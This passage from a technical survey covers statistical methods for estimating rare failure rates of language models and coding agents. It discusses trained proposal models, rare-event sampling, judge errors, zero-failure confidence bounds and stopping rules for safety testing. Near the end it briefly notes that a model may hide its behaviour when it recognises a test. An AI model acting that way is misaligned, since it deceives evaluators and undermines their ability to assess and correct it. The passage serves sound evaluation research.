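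The experiments used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). The "failures" were mostly appearances of particular tokens in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, because the researchers could calculate their true rates accurately. The rarest had a rate of about $10^{-9}$. The researchers compared methods by how many outputs each needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. For 50-token outputs and rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 outputs on average, and plain sampling about 92 million. Iterative unalignment took 37 minutes of computing time, including training, compared with an estimated 25 days for plain sampling.

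For more common failures, training costs more than it saves. The table shows results for GPT-2 when the output had to contain three given words in order:

| True rate | Outputs needed, plain sampling | Outputs needed after training | Gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 8 times |
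| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the three words could appear in any order, the largest gain was only 11 times, because the copy had to learn several ways to produce the same result. These tests also provided an unusually good training signal, the probability of the required words, and no equally direct signal is available for most harmful behaviour. Each copy also works for only one prompt and one kind of failure. Training a copy for 50-token outputs from GPT-2 took 18 minutes, so 1,000 prompts would take about 12 days.

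### When the proposal misses a likely failure

A copy that fails often can still miss a likely route to failure, which distorts the estimate just as the unknown second trigger did earlier. Suppose the coding agent can delete the files with either of two commands. In the original model, command A has a probability of 0.0000004 and command B 0.0000006, for a total of one in a million. Training raises the probability of A to 0.5 but that of B to only 0.0001.

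Each deletion with A then has a weight of 0.0000008, and each deletion with B has a weight of 0.006. B has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 outputs from the copy, and if it doesn't appear, the tester reports less than half the true rate. The formula above gives a $\chi^2$ of about 1,800, so measuring the rate to within about 10% takes 360,000 outputs from the copy instead of 100.

Checking the weights doesn't reveal the problem while B is absent, because all the observed failures have the same weight, as they would under a perfect proposal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, which uses the observed weights to adjust the penalty. A training signal that favours both commands would help, even if it also favoured many harmless outputs, because those only waste tests, whereas omitting a route to failure distorts the estimate.

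### Rare Event Analysis

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid training a proposal. They use transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics for studying rare changes in molecules. It starts from a complete output and changes it repeatedly:

1. Cut the output at a random point and let the original model write a new ending.
2. Compare the severity scores $s$ of the old and new versions. For outputs of fixed length, accept the new one with probability $\min\left(1, e^{b(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})}\right)$, where $b$ sets the strength of the bias. Otherwise keep the old one.
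3. Repeat this many times, then increase $b$ and continue.
4. Combine the outputs from all the biases and reweight them to the original model.

With $b = 0.5$, a new ending that lowers the score by 2 has a 37% chance of being accepted. The search can therefore leave one severe output and find others, though most of its steps are still at severe outputs.

For the last step, let $\alpha_j$ be the share of outputs collected under bias $b_j$. An output with score $s$ gets the weight

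$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{b_j s}/Z_j}, \qquad Z_j = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{b_j s}\right].$$

The averages $Z_j$ are unknown, but the method can estimate them together by comparing the scores under different biases, as long as those scores overlap. The original model's token probabilities cancel out of the weight. Dorman and colleagues therefore say the method can work through a standard interface, although the tester still needs a way to make the model continue a partial output.

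They applied it to TinyStories-8M, which should write text that children can read, and estimated how often it writes something very hard to read. They measured readability with an index based on the lengths of words and sentences. Plain sampling and the new method each used about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million outputs, so it could hardly detect rates below about 1 in 5 million. The new method gave estimates for outputs that were orders of magnitude rarer, but there are no independent values to check them against. When the researchers compared the full runs with their first halves, some estimates for the rarest outputs had changed by nearly their whole value. They conclude that these are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

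Many of the least readable outputs repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character called "Trurururu", which the index counts as a very long word. The model gave this text a high probability once it had begun. A developer could watch for repeated tokens during generation and stop such outputs early.

Yang and colleagues compared the method with their own on 10-token outputs from GPT-2, where they knew the true rates:

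| True rate | Iterative unalignment | Rare Event Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00062 | 0.00062 | 0.00060 |
| 0.000011 | 0.0000075 | 0.0000074 |
| 0.0000018 | 0.0000024 | 0 |
| 0.00000012 | 0.000000094 | 0 |
| 0.000000014 | 0.000000013 | 0 |

They allowed Rare Event Analysis 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. However, they used the same biases for every token, without tuning, and generated far fewer outputs than Dorman and colleagues had. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation would probably have found nothing below 0.00001 either. The comparison still shows that changing one ending at a time helps little when none of the changes comes close to the failure. The usual convergence checks may not reveal this problem, because a search that never leaves the harmless outputs can look stable.

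### Judges that err more often than the model fails

The tests with single tokens had an exact definition of failure. For most harmful behaviour, an automated judge has to decide, and the methods then estimate how often the judge reports a failure. If the true rate is $p$, the judge detects a share $d$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs, the rate of reported failures is

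$$m = d\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. Then the measured failure rate is $m = 0.00009 + 0.0010 = 0.0011$, which is 11 times the true rate. Better sampling can estimate $m$ more precisely, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

In principle, the tester can solve the equation for $p$, but this requires a very accurate value of $f$. Labelling 10,000 harmless outputs by hand gives an estimate of $f$ with a standard error of about 0.0003, three times the failure rate. Reducing that error to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 10 million labelled outputs. Checking the flagged outputs by hand, as in a search, is much easier, because only about 109 of 100,000 plain samples would be flagged. The corrected estimate would be about 10% too low because of the failures the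 judge missed.

Importance sampling changes how the judge's errors affect the estimate. Suppose half the outputs from a trained copy are real failures. Each failure has a weight of about 0.0002, and each harmless output has a weight of about 2. Among 1,000 outputs, the judge correctly flags about 450 failures, which together give an estimate of 0.00009. The judge also has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of the 500 harmless outputs, and a single false alarm raises the estimate to about 0.0021.

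The tester should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. An unusually large weight means either that the judge made a mistake or that the model failed in a way the proposal undersamples, as with command B. This check is less reliable if the training signal comes from the judge, because the copy may then learn to produce harmless text that the judge wrongly flags. Such false alarms can have weights as small as those of real failures.

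### Long agent runs with tools

Outputs in these experiments had at most 50 tokens for iterative unalignment and 100 for Rare Event Analysis, but an agent's run may be hundreds of times longer. Over such long runs the weights become unstable, as they did when the tester raised the chance of an error at every tool call. If each token raises the average squared weight by 0.1%, that average is 1.05 after 50 tokens but about 480 million after 20,000. A proposal for an agent would therefore have to alter only the few decisions that matter for the failure.

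Tool replies don't add to this problem, even if they are random. The original model and the copy use the same tools, so the probability of a reply after a given history cancels out of the weight, and the tester doesn't need to know it.

Copying a partial run is harder than copying partial text, because the tester also has to copy everything the agent may have changed. A working directory is easy to copy, but a live web service usually isn't. The tester can replay recorded replies from the service instead, but only until one of the copies makes a call that isn't in the recording.

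Rare Event Analysis would also be very slow for agents, because each change has to finish before the next can begin. Dorman and colleagues made 40,000 changes per chain at each bias. If rewriting half of an agent's run took 15 minutes, one chain would take over a year at a single bias. Weighted Ensemble can continue many runs at once, so it seems more practical when the tester can copy the environment.

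The savings would depend on finding an early sign of failure. Suppose the coding agent loses track of its folder in 1% of runs and deletes the files in 0.01% of those, which gives a deletion rate of one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs and, partway through, gives half of the places to copies of the ten or so confused runs. Each copy has a weight of 0.00002, and the variance of the estimate is about 50 times smaller than with plain sampling. But if half of the deletions happen without earlier confusion, almost all of the gain disappears, because the tester has halved the number of ordinary runs and each deletion among them counts about twice as much.

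## When to stop, and what a search without failures shows

Many searches for rare failures find none. The tester then has to decide whether to continue and, if not, what the clean results show. The answer depends on how the tester chose the tests.

### The bound after n clean tests

Suppose $n$ natural tests, drawn independently from the deployment distribution, all pass. If the averaged failure rate is $F$, this happens with probability $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

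$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. So 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 0.001. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to sets of harmful requests for language models. A clean result on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

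The 95% typically means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that this particular system's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To claim that, the tester needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing.

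### Two Bayesian answers

The simplest prior is uniform, with every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ tests without a failure, the average of the updated distribution is $1/(n+2)$, which is also the probability that the next test fails. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate in describing how BMW assessed an automated driving system. In its example, a sensor that missed none of 1,000 pedestrians gets a failure rate of 1/1002. Two other sensors missed one and two pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect somebody. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses a pedestrian with probability 0.000011. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss. Testing the sensors separately no longer reduces the number of encounters needed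 if the same conditions, such as heavy fog, blind two sensors at once.

A uniform prior is a strange starting point for a system that nearly always works, since it gives rates below 0.001 a probability of only 0.1%. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the tester for less. The tester might state only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some small value $\epsilon$. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the rate is below the required bound $b$. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the solution. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. The confidence after $n$ clean tests is then

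$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The table applies all three methods to the same clean results, with $b = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Average rate, uniform prior | Probability of a rate below 0.001, uniform prior | Conservative confidence, θ = 0.5 | Conservative confidence, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | 63% | 71% | 21% |
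| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00033 | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00010 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, one tester could report a failure rate of 0.00033 and another 0.001 from the same evidence, because the first figure is an average and the second an upper limit. The conservative method shows how prior belief affects the number of tests needed. For 95% confidence, a tester who starts with $\theta = 0.5$ needs about 3,300 tests without a failure, while one who starts with $\theta = 0.1$ needs about 5,700.

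A prior that is conservative for one claim may also not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that the next $m$ uses all succeed. With 3,000 clean tests, $\theta = 0.5$ and $m = 1{,}000$, their formula gives about 84%. For this claim, the worst prior puts its second half at a failure rate of about 0.00047 instead of just above 0.001, because a system with the higher rate would probably have failed during the tests.

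### When the bound does not hold

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, are drawn from the deployment distribution, and are run on the system that people will use. A search breaks this assumption by design. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that each test in a search depends on earlier results, so the usual statistics need a correction. In the running example, 3,000 scripted tests of ten harmless tool errors would all pass, even though the agent would still delete files in 0.1% of real runs.

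Kaur notes that tests without failures under one distribution don't limit the failure rate under another unless the tester can link the two. One such link is knowing that no condition is more than $W$ times as common in use as in the tests. If the tester also fixed the test distribution in advance, the bound on the failure rate in use becomes about $3W/n$. An attack in which a person adapts each prompt to the last reply has no fixed distribution, so Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

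Correlated tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If tests come in groups of $m$ similar prompts, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, a standard approximation is to divide the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests count as about 880, and the bound rises from 0.001 to roughly 0.0034. Repeating prompts can be worse. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on several models and found that a small share of prompt-model pairs accounted for most failures. In the extreme case, where a prompt either always fails or never does, running 300 prompts ten times each gives the same bound as running them once, 0.01.

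Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can limit the confidence gained from passing tests. Salako and Zhao consider the possibility that passes cluster, for example because the test cases are unrepresentatively easy or the check for failures is broken. Suppose the tester with $\theta = 0.5$ gives a 5% probability to positively correlated results. In the worst case, this correlation lets an unacceptable system pass almost any number of tests. By Salako and Zhao's method, the tester's confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 is 84% after 3,000 clean tests, peaks at about 85% near 4,500, and falls to 79% after 10,000, because a very long clean record starts to suggest a broken test more than a good system. If the tester instead gives the 50% probability to a system with no faults at all, confidence never falls, but it levels off at 91%. More tests of the same kind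 can't resolve the doubt, so the tester has to check the test set-up.

Restarting the tests after each repair can make a faulty system more likely to pass. Suppose a developer runs up to five series of 3,000 tests, stopping each series at the first failure and making a repair that has no effect before starting the next. A system with a failure rate of 0.001 then has a 23% chance of completing at least one series without a failure, compared with 5% for a single series. Even if the system doesn't change, a change in the deployment distribution can invalidate the bound, for example if the dangerous tool error becomes more common.

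### What a clean targeted search supports

A search that finds no failures still supports a claim about the conditions it covered. Suppose the tester scripts each of ten suspected tool errors five times, and all 50 tests pass. The average failure rate across those ten errors is then below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The ten errors make up 2% of all errors in use, so they add at most 0.0012 to the agent's averaged failure rate. If the tester had instead used the same 250 units on natural tests and all of them had passed, the limit on the whole failure rate would be 0.012. The targeted limit is ten times lower, but it doesn't cover the other 98% of errors.

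With continuous conditions, the tester has to rely on a surrogate model to predict results between tests. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester can conclude when a search finds no failures. The method divides the test space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the safety margin in each. It classes a box as safe if even a pessimistic prediction of the lowest margin is above zero, and as failing if even an optimistic prediction of the highest margin is below zero. It keeps dividing and sampling the undecided boxes, and produces a map of safe, failing and undecided regions with an estimate of how much of the space fails.

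The separate models help when the margin changes faster in some parts of the space than in others. But the map depends on those models being right. In the earlier example, where the agent deletes files only at a delay of 20 seconds, a smooth model fitted to the other delays could classify the whole range as safe. The share of the space that fails also doesn't measure how often the system fails in use.

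Another measure comes from fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the program as a species and estimates the probability that the next input discovers a new one. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Suppose 3,000 natural runs of the coding agent include 60 sequences of tool calls that each appeared once. The next run then has about a 2% chance of showing a new sequence. If every deletion would involve a new sequence, the deletion rate is at most about 2%, a bound 20 times weaker than the one from counting failures. The estimate is more useful as a warning that much of the agent's behaviour remains unseen.

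### Dividing 3,000 units

One series of tests therefore can't do both jobs well. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division in software engineering. Directed testing is used to find defects to repair, while operational testing uses cases drawn as they occur in use to assess reliability.

For the coding agent, the tester can reserve part of the budget for scripted tests of suspected errors, at 5 units each, and spend the rest on natural tests, at 1 unit each. The table compares three ways to spend 3,000 units. The last two columns give the chance of seeing at least one deletion, depending on whether the list of suspects includes the dangerous error:

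| Targeted part | Natural tests | Upper bound if all natural tests pass | Dangerous error on the list | Dangerous error not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.0010 | – | 95% |
| 10 suspects, 5 times each (250 units) | 2,750 | 0.0011 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 60 suspects, 5 times each (1,500 units) | 1,500 | 0.0020 | 99.3% | 78% |

The small targeted part barely weakens the bound, and it raises the overall chance of finding the failure if the list has at least a 23% chance of including the dangerous error. It helps most with rarer failures. If the dangerous error were ten times less common, 3,000 natural tests would find it 26% of the time, whereas the second plan would find it 98% of the time if it were on the list. The larger list doubles the bound, so it makes sense only if the tester's suspicions are much less precise.

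If every test in the second plan passes, the natural tests support a rate below 0.0011. At a rate of 0.0011, a million runs would include about 1,100 deletions. The targeted tests make it unlikely that any one suspect causes a deletion in half of its runs, but a suspect that does so in 5% of runs would pass all five of its tests 77% of the time. The targeted tests also don't lower the overall bound, because the limit for the suspects alone is 0.0012, which is above 0.0011.

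When the aim is to bound the failure rate, the tester should run the targeted tests first, repair any failures, and save the natural tests for the version that will be released. Natural tests run before a repair are evidence about an older system. The search described earlier started with natural tests because they were the easiest way to find a failure without a list of suspected causes. If one of the 2,750 natural tests fails and the developer releases the system anyway, the 95% upper bound rises to about 0.0017.

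### Stopping rules

A tester who doesn't want to fix the budget in advance can use the rule from *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which is to stop when no candidate test has an expected improvement greater than its cost. In the original delay example, the highest expected improvement after the first two tests was about 0.15, at a delay of 50 seconds. The tester would continue if a test cost the equivalent of 0.1 points of severity, but would stop if it cost the equivalent of 0.2 points, and so miss the score of 1.6 that the next test would have produced.

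Xie and colleagues prove that this stopping rule, used with either of two matching acquisition rules, does at least as well on average as stopping after the first test, counting both the quality of the result and the money spent. The guarantee relies on the surrogate model, which is its main weakness when failures are rare. After many passed tests, a surrogate with a long length scale predicts no improvement anywhere, so the search stops too soon.

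The tester also has to put a value on finding a failure. Suppose finding the deletion error is worth 10,000 units and the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that it exists. If the error would cause a deletion in 0.1% of natural tests, the expected gain from the next test starts at 5 units and falls below the cost of 1 unit after about 2,200 clean tests. If the error would cause a deletion in only 0.01% of tests, the expected gain starts at 0.5 units, so the tester never begins. When to stop therefore depends on the failure rate, which the tester doesn't know. Simpler rules don't avoid this problem. A rule that stops when the best result hasn't changed for a while would end almost any search for a rare failure before finding one, since the result stays the same until the first failure.

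Another rule is to continue until the natural tests support a required bound on the failure rate. This needs no surrogate model, but it rejects many good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. After one failure, the tester may be tempted to extend the series to about 4,740 tests, where a single failure is compatible with the same bound. Allowing this extension raises the probability of accepting a system with a failure rate of 0.001 from 5% to about 7.6%, so the tester has to plan for it in advance.

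The required bound should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 0.001 and "safe" means 0.0005, Kaur calculates that release requires 9,204 tests without a failure.

Some testers stop when an estimate of the remaining risk falls below a limit. In fuzzing that learns from earlier results, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, and the usual estimates don't allow for this. Böhme and Liyanage's *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) warns that the search may need to run orders of magnitude longer than such an estimate indicates. An estimate can also be too cautious. According to Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, stopping by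 the Good–Turing estimate would waste seven times as much time as stopping by their estimator, which allows for dependence.

Testers can check the search itself by running it on planted failures. The developer makes copies of the system with known faults, such as a coding agent altered to delete files after a particular tool error, and the tester searches them without knowing which error triggers the fault. If the search finds the fault in all of 20 independently altered copies, its true recovery rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure bound applied to missed faults. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses the same bound to report an upper limit of 13.9% on an evaluator's false-detection rate, after the evaluator made no false detections on 20 components, and restricts the claim to components of the kind sampled.

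Kaur recommends a similar check using a reference model known to have the harmful capability. Suppose the search reports a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, a search that reports no failure lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the search reports failures in 90% of both kinds, the same result leaves the probability at 50%, so the tester also needs controls without the fault.

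Planted failures test a search only against faults that somebody thought to invent. A search that finds 20 faults, each triggered by a single tool error, may still miss one that needs three unusual conditions together. The developer should include faults of different kinds and rarities, and someone other than the person who chose the suspects should plant them. Kaur adds that a model may hide its behaviour when it recognises a test, in which case success on the reference model overstates what the search would find in the real model.

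### What an efficient search has to beat

Showing that a search is efficient requires comparing it with random sampling that uses the same total resources, including those used for training, tuning, building scripted replies and checking reported failures. The speed-up from Uesato and colleagues' predictor was much smaller once they counted its training. For the coding agent, a targeted test takes five times the resources of a natural one, so it is more efficient only if it is more than five times as likely to cause a failure.

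Zhao and colleagues show that targeted testing isn't always more efficient than random testing, even when every test takes the same effort. They compare random driving with targeted tests divided equally among $n$ types of scenario, for a vehicle that fails in only one type. A test of that type is equally likely to trigger the failure under either method. Targeted testing is better if the type makes up much less than $1/n$ of real driving, and worse if it makes up much more. With 20 types, each gets 5% of the targeted tests. A failure confined to a type that makes up 1% of driving is easier to find with targeted tests, while one confined to a type that makes up 30% is easier to find with random driving.

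Random sampling can be a weak baseline when failures lie in unusual conditions, so a search should also outperform a space-filling design, which spreads tests evenly over the settable conditions. This comparison shows whether the search's results are helping it choose better tests. Until it finds a failure, a pass/fail search that uses an upper confidence bound only spreads its tests out, so any advantage over a space-filling design must come from graded scores, data from earlier systems or failures already found.

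Tests chosen by someone who knows the system are often the hardest baseline for a search algorithm to beat. If the dangerous error is on an engineer's list of ten suspects, testing the list finds the coding agent's failure using 77.5 units on average. An algorithm that needed 500 units would beat natural testing, which needs 1,000, but would be a poor replacement for the engineer. The comparison should give the engineer and the algorithm the same starting information, and should include cases where the engineer's list omits the dangerous error.

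A single comparison is unreliable because the number of tests needed to find a first failure varies widely. Natural testing takes 1,000 tests on average to find the deletion, but about one time in ten it succeeds within the first 100. Even with ten repeats, the average has a standard error of about 32%. A fair comparison therefore needs many repeats and has to count those that found nothing.

It also needs the right measure of success. Zhao and colleagues point out that a search can find many bugs even though fixing them hardly improves safety. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. If the developer wants a safer system, the better search is the one that leaves the lower failure rate after repairs, even if it finds fewer failures.
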